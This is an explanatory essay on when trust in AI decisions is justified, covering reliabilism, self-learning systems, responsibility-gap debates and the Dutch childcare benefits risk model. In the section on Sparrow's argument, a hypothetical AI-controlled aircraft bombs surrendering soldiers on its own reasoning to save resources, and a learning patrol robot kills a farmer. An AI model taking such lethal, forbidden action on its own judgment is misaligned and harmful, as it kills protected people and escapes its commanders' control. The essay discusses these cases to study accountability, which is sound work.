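# Justified Trust in AI Decisions: Law, Ethics and Systems That Keep Learning

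## What it takes to trust an AI decision with good reason

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials, doctors and soldiers who make them. Most of these systems use machine learning. Developers fit a mathematical model to past examples, such as old benefit claims or labelled X-rays, instead of writing rules by hand, and the model then scores new cases. An accurate model may still be a black box, meaning that its users cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Some models also keep changing after deployment. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have therefore asked when a person who acts on such an output, or is affected by it, has good reason to trust it.

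### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They distinguish it from reliance, which is what the person does with the machine. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. A clerk may follow a risk score they think is worthless because that is quicker than arguing against it.

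Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system and its makers that warrant relying on the system, whether or not anyone does. In *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) say that trustworthiness depends on the scenario and on what the user needs in it. They also point out that it can change over a system's life, if only because sensors age.

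Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them. These tendencies are usually called automation bias (accepting a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong) and algorithm aversion (rejecting its advice even when it is better than one's own judgment). Telling everyone to be more sceptical would not obviously help. In a 1993 experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

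The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Users must be able to tell these cases apart, and their trust must also change as the system's capability changes, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. This is hard when the system keeps learning, because a user whose trust is well calibrated in March can be badly calibrated by June without having done anything differently.

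Trust can also match capability by luck, so *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) counts trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. If trust is warranted, making the model worse would reduce it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional. Well-funded projects tend to have both good screens and good models, so her trust will often match the tool's quality. But it is unwarranted, because she would still trust the tool if someone swapped in a bad model. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring users' trust, changing the model's real quality, and measuring trust again.

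Jacovi and colleagues also insist on specifying what a person trusts a system *to do*. One such "contract" is accuracy and another is equal treatment of ethnic groups, and evidence that a system meets one may not be evidence that it meets the other. Justified trust is therefore reliance based on good evidence that the system will do what the situation requires.

### Two grounds for believing a black box

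A patient might believe a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies or has a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish trust based on a system's reasoning from trust based on its behaviour.

Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough that people can read their reasoning directly. For other models, developers can attach an explanation tool. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model around a single prediction and lists the inputs that counted for and against it. For a diagnosis of flu, sneezing and headache might count for it and the absence of fatigue against it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the tool is one more algorithm, and that the user has no independent reason to think it describes the original model faithfully. This objection seems right about add-on explanations,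 but it does not apply to models that people can read directly. Even with those models, a reader needs some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like, and a layperson often has none.

The alternative is to judge a system by how well it performs, without examining its inner workings. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, called this position computational reliabilism and developed it for computer simulations. They drew on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability supplies "defeasible reasons" to use an output, which later evidence can overturn.

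Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because randomised trials show that the drugs help. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, describe a trial that applied this method to AI. Researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women in breast screening to either two human readers or one human reader with an AI system. The first results, from 2023, showed similar cancer detection in both groups and much less work for staff in the AI group, and the researchers could establish this without examining the model's inner workings.

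A good score by itself is not enough, and the reliabilists do not claim that it is. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of robustness, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, shows why the list has to be that long. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to separate "criminals" (people whom courts had convicted or police were seeking) from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. With randomly assigned labels, performance fell to 48%, so the network had picked up some real pattern in the photos. Yet no one is justified in believing a stranger to be a criminal because of the curve of his mouth. The labels record what police and courts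 did, and a test against those labels can show only that the network reproduces them. (Durán uses the case against transparency too, but he concedes in a footnote that a good explanation tool might have exposed the problem.)

Who reads the output also matters. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a rescue robot that labels objects on its operator's screen, for example "door, 100%". Unlike a developer who knows the system's limits, a novice takes this as certainty. The person and the machine together therefore have to be reliable, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that the required standard rises with the moral stakes. Few users can check any of this themselves, so users depend on certifiers, who may want an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

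### What a record covers

The main objection to trusting a record is that it holds only for the conditions and the version in which someone gathered it. A little statistics makes this exact. Suppose a developer has finished a spam filter and tests it on $N$ fresh emails, drawn at random from the kind of mail it will face. Let $a$ be the filter's true accuracy on such mail and $\hat a$ its accuracy in the test. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

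$$\Pr\big(|\hat a - a| > \delta\big) \le 2e^{-2N\delta^2}.$$

With 1,000 emails, the chance that the test result differs from the true accuracy by more than five percentage points is below 1.4%. The formula doesn't depend on how the filter works, which is the core of the reliabilist's case. But the guarantee assumes that the mail keeps coming from the same source and that the filter doesn't change.

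*Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan, 2024) describes how the assumption about conditions fails. Symptoms that once predicted COVID-19 became less useful as the virus mutated. Using a model can also change the conditions it was built for, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a popular filter. Reliability can also vary by location. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Grote and colleagues also give a warning that applies to new versions. If developers consult the same test emails while choosing a model, its score on those emails will be too high, so strictly speaking a test set should be used only once.

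A reliabilist can rightly answer that robustness tests and expert judgment provide some evidence about performance beyond the tested conditions. Grote and colleagues reply that methods for predicting shifts in those conditions provably work only in stylised settings, and that experts in fields like criminal justice still disagree about how much weight a model deserves. Reliabilism may therefore presuppose the standards it should supply. Averages can also hide serious errors. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose challenge Durán answers in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), argues that egregious errors count against reliability however rare they are. For example, a system that gets 999 out of 1,000 chemotherapy doses right is not obviously reliable if the remaining dose is ten times too high.

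### Locked, retrained and self-learning systems

Whether the version changes depends on the kind of system, and the spam filter can show all three kinds.

In a **locked** system, the model does not change after approval or release. For example, a vendor trains a spam filter in January, sells it and does not update it. By June the filter misses more spam because spammers write differently, but the model is the same, so an auditor can rerun January's test on it.

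In a **retrained** system, the developer updates the model between releases, and each version stays fixed while in use. Here the vendor collects users' complaints and releases a new filter every month. April's filter may catch a new scam but also start blocking invoices that March's filter let through. The vendor could discover this by testing April's filter before release, but not from March's record.

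A **self-learning** system updates its own model during use, based on the data it receives. A self-learning spam filter, for example, adjusts itself each time its owner clicks "spam". After a few months, two colleagues who bought the same product have different filters, and the vendor has tested neither. If one of them keeps marking her bank's newsletters as spam, her filter may start to hide the bank's fraud warnings too.

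Many systems called "self-learning" stop learning before they are put into use, because their developers train them once and then fix the model. The label then means only that the rules came from data and not from a programmer. Durán and Jongsma use the word both for algorithms that continuously adapt their own procedures and for classifiers that developers train on labelled images. This double use is common, and it encourages people to blame learning for problems that have another source.

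Opacity and change are separate properties. A simple filter might keep a list of words, each with a weight, and revise the list after every click. Anyone can read that list, even though it changes from day to day. A large neural network may be unreadable and yet stay the same for years.

| Difficulty | Locked | Retrained | Self-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say why the model gave this output | If it is a black box | If it is a black box | If it is a black box |
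| The world has moved away from the test conditions | Until someone replaces the model | Until a release that corrects for it | Until the model adapts, if it adapts correctly |
| The model in use is not the one that passed the test | No | After each release, unless the developer tests again | From the first update onwards |
| Nobody can rerun an old decision | Only if the inputs are lost | If the old version or inputs are lost | Unless someone saved the model's state and the inputs |

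Only the last two rows concern change in the model. The second row describes evidence going out of date, which can happen even with a frozen, fully readable model, and learning during use partly remedies it. Opacity makes the other problems harder to catch. Ratti and Zuchowski observe that doctors can foresee that a COVID-19 mutation will make a diagnostic model unreliable only if they know which symptoms the model uses.

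### What law and ethics ask of a decision

Knowing that an output is probably true does not settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that reliably flags premature babies at risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once; others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. Choosing between the two approaches requires judgment, and the people affected have their own claims on the decision.

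People affected by a decision can often demand **reasons** for it. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions, and United States law entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. A track record is of little use here, because an applicant who learns that 97% of a bank's refusals were correct still doesn't know why she was refused. Schmidt and Blatt, though broadly sympathetic to reliabilism, doubt that it can replace explanation in many sensitive uses.

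Reasons matter largely because they let a person contest the decision before someone with the power to change it. If an applicant learns that the bank counted a debt she had repaid, she can bring the receipt, but she wouldn't know to do so if she were told only her score. Establishing equal treatment requires different evidence, since errors can fall mostly on one group even when the average result is good. Testers can compare error rates between groups, but Jacovi and colleagues caution that fairness has several formal measures and that no system can satisfy them all.

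People under attack in war cannot ask for reasons or appeal in time. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, therefore places duties on the attacker before an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out three principles. The International Committee of the Red Cross also regards them as customary law, binding on states that are not party to the Protocol.

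**Distinction** requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, attackers must presume a person is a civilian.

Even when the target is lawful, **proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Lawyers judge this by what a reasonable commander could have known at the time, not by how many civilians died.

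**Precautions in attack** require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

A record of correct recognition can support a judgment about distinction if the conditions of use match those in which the record was made. A record of correct proportionality judgments is harder to define because there is no agreed set of right answers to test against.

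Finally, **someone has to answer** for the decision. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI include accountability, with measures for redress, among their seven requirements, but they are ethical guidance, not law. Binding duties come from other sources, such as liability rules, administrative law and the responsibility of military commanders. Some philosophers hold that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly answer for a harm because no one controlled or could foresee what the machine did. Durán and Jongsma disagree in the case of medicine, arguing that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. The comparison works well for an opaque system that stays as it was when the doctor learned to use it, but less well for one that keeps learning, because an MRI scanner does not change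 how it reads patients between appointments.

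## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does

The best-known argument for a responsibility gap is about machines that change between one use and the next. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) claimed that neither the makers nor the operators of "learning automata" have enough control over them to deserve blame for what they do. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which no one is responsible. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons. Critics of these arguments disagree about which step fails, and some accept the conclusion but don't find it troubling.

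### Matthias's premises

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, because the manual told her what the machine would do and so gave her control of it. If the machine doesn't work as described, the manufacturer is responsible. Likewise, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, its manufacturer is. These judgments rest on the first premise, that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between suitable alternatives. Sometimes nobody meets that condition. For example, if a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, society bears the loss.

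The second premise is that both the maker and the operator lose control of a machine that rewrites its own rules in use. Matthias imagines an elevator system that learns a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it can't predict what a particular elevator will do on a particular morning, because that depends on what the system has learned from the people in the building.

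A system that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly, so some errors are part of its normal operation and no one can call them defects.

Matthias also argues that two ways of keeping someone responsible won't work. One is to have a person watch the machine, but no one can supervise a controller that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower faster than a person can follow. The other is to use simpler machines that people can check, but he thinks these can't do the jobs society now wants done.

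In a hypothetical case, an army stations an armed patrol robot along the fence of a depot, with permission to fire on attackers. Every night the robot uses the guards' reports to adjust its model of what an attacker looks like. In the first two months, raiders carrying rifles come up a dry riverbed twice, and the robot stops them both times. By the third month it has learned to treat anyone who comes up the riverbed with a long object as an attacker, and one evening it kills a farmer carrying a spade. The manufacturer had tested the robot thoroughly, but the robot had not yet learned this rule. The captain who deployed it knew from the manual that it would adapt to local conditions, and she had seen it make no mistakes in two months. On Matthias's account, neither could have foreseen the rule, so neither is to blame for the farmer's death.

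### Sparrow on weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses a starker case. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and it does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot would be charged with a war crime for this. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then looks for someone to hold responsible.

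The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. And if the system learns from experience, its choices may depend as much on that experience as on their code. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that this may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, its orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

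The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that could move other people to pity. A robot that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* reconsiders this part of the argument, but most critics accept it and focus on the commander's responsibility.

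Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. They make real choices, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children understand too little to be held responsible for what they do. He expects autonomous weapons to be like this too, more than tools but less than moral agents.

Sparrow concedes that an officer can be responsible for what artillery hits even though it is unpredictable. This undermines Matthias's argument, which derives the responsibility gap from unpredictability alone. Sparrow's own argument therefore requires a machine with something like beliefs and ends of its own. The depot robot has only numerical weights for outlines and directions of approach, so by Sparrow's test it looks much more like a stray shell than a child soldier, and the captain would be responsible for what happened to the farmer.

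### Control over a risk

An obvious reply to both arguments is that the captain chose to use a machine she knew would change. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses this example to explain what philosophers call tracing, or following responsibility back to an earlier moment when the person still had control.

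Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He is right that blame for deploying the robot is different from blame for killing the farmer, but it is often more useful to ask about the deployment, including whether the captain could have switched the learning off and whether anyone looked at what had changed after the second raid. If a fixed model would have guarded the fence nearly as well, using a learning one without checks was reckless. If the manufacturer knew that the robot learned coincidental patterns and didn't disclose it, much of the fault is the manufacturer's. Something like Matthias's gap remains only if everyone took proper care and every alternative was worse.

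The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives a more exact version of the reply. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it, and would not occur if she didn't, in all relevantly similar situations. Now compare two outcomes:

- A: the robot patrols and shoots this farmer.
- B: the robot patrols and shoots someone or no one.

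The captain did not control A, because on a slightly different evening the farmer would have stayed at home. But she did control B, because without her order there would have been no patrol and no risk. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to make her responsible. If a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random, he doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

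The captain, unlike the killer, meant no harm, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who orders a risky rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. She may have done nothing wrong, but she must still explain why she took the risk. Commanders answer for their human subordinates in much the same way, although they do not control each shot.

Matthias has an answer of sorts to this. He writes that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against error and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. This seems much too strong, because by that standard no one who took a calculated risk, including the artillery officer, would be responsible for the result. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is a better reply. An adult soldier who murders a prisoner is guilty himself, whatever we think of his officer, but when a child or a robot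 does it, all the blame falls on an officer who did not control the act. But the comparison also helps Himmelreich, because people do blame the adults who send children to fight. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to enlist children under fifteen, and the recruiter's guilt doesn't depend on foreseeing whom the child will shoot.

Himmelreich's argument has two limits. First, control over B amounts to little more than control over whether to deploy the robot. The argument therefore shows that the captain must explain herself, and perhaps apologise, but not that she is blameworthy, as Himmelreich himself acknowledges. Second, Himmelreich expects armed forces to test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. For the depot robot, any such figure describes the model that left the factory. By the third month the captain knows, as anyone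 would, that something could go wrong, but she has no idea how likely it is. This hardly excuses her, since accepting an unmeasured risk is usually worse than accepting a measured one. But she could not have committed this fault in this form with a machine that stayed the same.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also move the discussion from blame to risk. They deny that there are responsibility gaps, arguing that some harms are blameless and that someone, perhaps a designer, manufacturer or regulator, is indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. That seems the right question for the depot robot, but it can't be answered once and for all because the robot's risk changes every night.

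### Whether a gap would matter

Other philosophers attack the conclusion more directly. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. It is also easy to find too many responsible people, since the engineers, the captain, the officials who bought the robot and the guards whose reports trained it all contributed to the farmer's death. In practice this can be almost as bad as having no one responsible, because each can blame the others.

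Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This objection is about the word "gap", which Königs could drop while still claiming that some harms are nobody's fault and that society can cope with them. Matthias's Mars rover is such a case. Sparrow has a more substantial answer, at least for war. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave no one to answer for a death, but he objects to a weapon that *typically* does so. The farmer's family has a much stronger claim than a stranded executive, who may be content with an apology and some money.

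Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. When every option wrongs somebody, it may be a relief that nobody has to take the blame for choosing. Even if this is right about tragic choices, it doesn't apply to the farmer's death, because nobody had to choose between him and the depot.

Part of the trouble may be that "responsibility gap" covers several things. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in culpability, which they take to be Matthias's subject, from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The farmer's death could involve all four. A court may find no one culpable. The captain may be unable to tell the family why the robot fired, and the defence ministry may be unable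 to tell parliament. Perhaps nobody felt it was their job to check what the robot was learning before the shooting. An explanation of the shot would help the captain and the ministry, but it would not make anyone culpable. A clear duty to inspect each update might have prevented the death.

Two papers also trace the problem to the concept. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think the problem lies in how people think about responsibility and not in any advanced technology. Both papers may well be right about much of the debate, but even with better concepts, the captain would not know about a rule that her robot had learned since its last test.

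Records might help somewhat more. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department centre for security studies, points out that human decisions under fire have always been opaque. An AI system can record what information it considered and which options it rejected, which gives investigators evidence against a commander. A log of the robot's nightly updates could show when the riverbed rule appeared and whether anyone had looked. But unless someone read the log earlier, this would come to light only after the farmer was dead. DKI APCSS itself sees the ethical problem as behaviour that may not be predictable enough, which is close to Matthias's starting point.

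### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how to build systems so that no responsibility gap arises. Campaigners and diplomats had already demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons, without much agreement on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of such control on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia that keeps someone indoors even when a neighbour needs rescuing does not respond to reasons, and a process implanted by brainwashing is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to people and machines acting together.

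Their **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. The system should register children at the target if there are any, report none if there are none, and change what it does accordingly. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well, but which researchers found had relied on snow in the background. The depot robot failed in a similar way, because it responded to the riverbed and the long object rather than to whether someone was attacking, which was the relevant reason for firing.

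The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the robot's engineers know that it learns false patterns from coincidences, but assume that the army will check for this. The captain knows that she answers for the robot, but thinks that adapting means getting better. Between them they know everything the condition requires, but no one person knows all of it, so on this account there is still a responsibility gap.

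Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot, so the account is less strict than the demand by some campaigners for a human decision before each attack. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is plainly guilty.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can meet the tracing condition just because a rule tells them to. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Most of these answers also go out of date when the weapon keeps learning. The designers therefore have a duty to make checking possible. For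 the depot robot, this might mean a readable list each morning of what had changed. The army could also change the surroundings, for instance by fencing off the riverbed so that no farmer could walk up it.

Their account does not specify whose reasons a system should track, or how reliably. That is reasonable in a general theory, but two people could accept the theory and still disagree about whether the depot robot was ever under control.

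### Blame and liability

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his gap look wider than it is. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for a harm it caused even if it did nothing wrong. Legislators can therefore make the army or the manufacturer pay the farmer's family, even if no one could have foreseen the rule. Product liability law does, however, have difficulty with goods that change after sale.

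Criminal guilt is harder to assign by decree, because it usually requires knowledge or intention. The captain didn't know of the rule or mean to kill a civilian. She could still be convicted if a court finds that she was reckless and the applicable law treats recklessness as sufficient, or if a doctrine such as command responsibility applies to her. Otherwise, the family may receive compensation without anyone being convicted.

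Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an office-holder agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the post. Someone would then at least be answerable for every death, and their consent would remove some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that responsibility without the relevant control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. An officer who accepted responsibility for the robot without understanding it would also be poorly placed to prevent the next death, and preventing further deaths is a large part of the purpose of tracing.

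### Which premises need learning during use

Suppose the manufacturer had trained the robot once, on records of old raids that all happened to come along riverbeds, and had then frozen the model. It could still have killed the farmer in the same way. No one could have read the rule off the network's weights, the robot would have fired too quickly for anyone to intervene, and it would have failed the tracking condition just as badly. Most of the argument therefore applies to any opaque system, and parts of it to any fallible one. Parts of Sparrow's argument also apply to frozen models. He worries about fighter pilots who must trust an AI's labels for friend and foe, and a model that never changes could produce those labels.

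One of Matthias's own examples, a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, doesn't depend on learning during use either. Its designers knowingly accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, and that choice harms healthy patients who are wrongly diagnosed with cancer.

A frozen model can at least be tested. Matthias says that even tests cannot fully check a system that learns in use, because what it has stored "always changes". If the army had unloaded a frozen robot's gun and sent volunteers with spades up the riverbed in front of it, the army would have found the rule, and someone might have been negligent for not running such a test. The same test on the learning robot in its first week would have found nothing.

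So the premise that depends on the machine learning during use is that no one could have discovered the rule by testing the machine before deployment. Even that premise depends on how the army chose to run the robot. The army could have let the robot collect the guards' reports but tested each new model before putting it into use. The robot would then have been a retrained system, and testers could have found the riverbed rule before the farmer came by.

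## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its self-learning risk model

The Dutch tax authority could have run that kind of test on a real system. In 2013 its benefits department began using a risk classification model, which officials described as self-learning, to pick out childcare benefit applications that were likely to contain mistakes. In roughly the same period the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and claimed back money that many had long since spent on childcare. The Dutch government resigned over this in January 2021. The model did discriminate, but it probably changed less often than the word "self-learning" suggests, and rules and people caused the worst of the damage. The case has still become a standard warning about learning algorithms in government.

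### From application to manual review

The Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for low-income families, and about 583,000 households receive the benefit. The state pays in advance, usually before anyone has checked the application, and works out the exact amount later, so parents who received too much must repay the difference. According to the department's director, the model was meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments.

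Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published in July 2020. The department trained the model on past applications that it had judged correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard of several dozen indicators, each with points attached. The indicators included the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority's decision to fine the finance minister, also mentions the number of children.

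Every month the department used the scorecard to give each new application or change a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its score. One employee told the regulator that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to an official for manual review. But the department wrote that officials in principle reviewed everything above 0.8, and then the highest scores below that. The department approved low-scoring applications automatically.

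The citizenship indicator was crude. A person with Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, while a German and a Ghanaian both counted as non-Dutch. The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points for one value of this indicator and minus 1 for the other. Applicants whose nationality was missing or unknown also got 8. The 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants, since the regulator found that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk score. The indicator couldn't produce a high score alone, but it could push an application over the threshold when other indicators were high.

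The reviewing official could check the applicant's details, phone her, request documents by letter or invite her to the counter. Meanwhile, the department could withhold the payment. The official could see the applicant's nationality in the file, but not which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority confirmed to the regulator that the official did not know why the system had selected a case.

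This seems a bad way to use even an accurate model. If an official knows that a family has chosen a daycare centre 80 kilometres from home, he can ask why, learn that the grandmother lives there, and close the file. An official who knows only that the model gave the file a high risk score has no specific question to ask, so he has to look for anything wrong. Among a year's contracts, invoices and timesheets, he may well find a small error unrelated to the score.

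Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box. It was one for the official and the parents, but a scorecard is about as readable as a model can be, and anyone who had it could have seen how many points it gave for citizenship. The department could have made the model much less opaque by showing officials the points.

### What the model learned from, and how often

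The department told the national ombudsman that the model learned from new examples of good and incorrect applications. The tax authority added that it updated the model "regularly", and that these updates introduced some indicators and removed others. Amnesty International goes further, describing an algorithm that changed how it worked "independently and autonomously".

The documents fit the tax authority's description better. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards, dated March, June, September and December 2016, August 2017, May and October 2018, and April 2019. If the series is complete, the department retrained the model every three months at first and later every five to nine months, and each scorecard stayed the same while in use. In that case, the model was periodically retrained rather than self-learning. The department had time to examine each new version before releasing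 it and could have found the citizenship indicator.

Much less is known about the model before March 2016, because the department did not document its earlier training runs. The tax authority says that the model used citizenship from 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from 2016 onwards. Nobody can therefore reconstruct why the model selected one family and not another during roughly its first three years.

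Even for the later years, neither the regulator's findings nor Amnesty's report makes clear what the labels were. An "incorrect" application might have been one that an official corrected, one that ended in a repayment, or one that somebody called fraudulent, and a model would learn something very different from each. It is also unclear whether unchecked applications went into the training data as correct ones, which could affect the model's errors.

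### How checking can create its own evidence

Suppose an agency pays benefits to two groups, A and B, of 10,000 people each, and 5% of the files in each group contain an error. The agency can check 1,000 files. Because of an old suspicion about group A, it checks 800 files from that group and 200 from group B, choosing at random within each group. Its officials find every error in the files they open.

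| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Files with an error | 500 | 500 |
| Files checked | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate if unchecked files count as correct | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Error rate among checked files only | 5% | 5% |

If the agency labels all unchecked files "correct" and trains its next model on the result, group A seems four times as risky as group B. The difference comes entirely from the checking. With a true error rate $p$, $N$ files in each group, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ checks, the ratio of the two apparent rates is

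$$\frac{p\,c_A/N}{p\,c_B/N}=\frac{c_A}{c_B}.$$

The true error rate cancels out, so the model has learned how often officials checked each group. It can even rate group A as riskier, as officials had assumed, when group B has the higher error rate. If group B's true error rate were 10%, its 200 checks would find 20 errors against 40 in group A, and group A would still seem twice as risky.

The effect on the bias depends on how the agency uses the scores. If it divides the next 1,000 checks in proportion to the apparent risk, group A gets 800 again and the bias stays the same, now with data that seem to support it. If the agency instead sends all its checks to the riskier group, it finds 50 errors in group A and none in group B, and the next model will rate group B as error-free. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's output determines which data the agency collects, and those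 data train the next model.

Training only on files that someone has checked, as in the last row of the table, solves the problem here because the officials picked files at random within each group. In practice, officials pick files that already look suspicious, so the checked files are a poor guide to the rest. An agency that wants to know its real error rates therefore has to check some files chosen at random. That costs money, because most of those files will be in order.

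All of this can happen without a model that learns during use. It is enough to retrain a model once a year, or for a manager to use last year's fraud statistics to decide where to send inspectors.

It is uncertain whether the Dutch model had such a loop, but there are some grounds for suspicion. The finance minister told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the citizenship indicator had been added to the model because of findings from earlier supervision. If inspectors had been checking foreigners more often, they would have found more mistakes among them, and the model would have reflected that pattern before its first training run.

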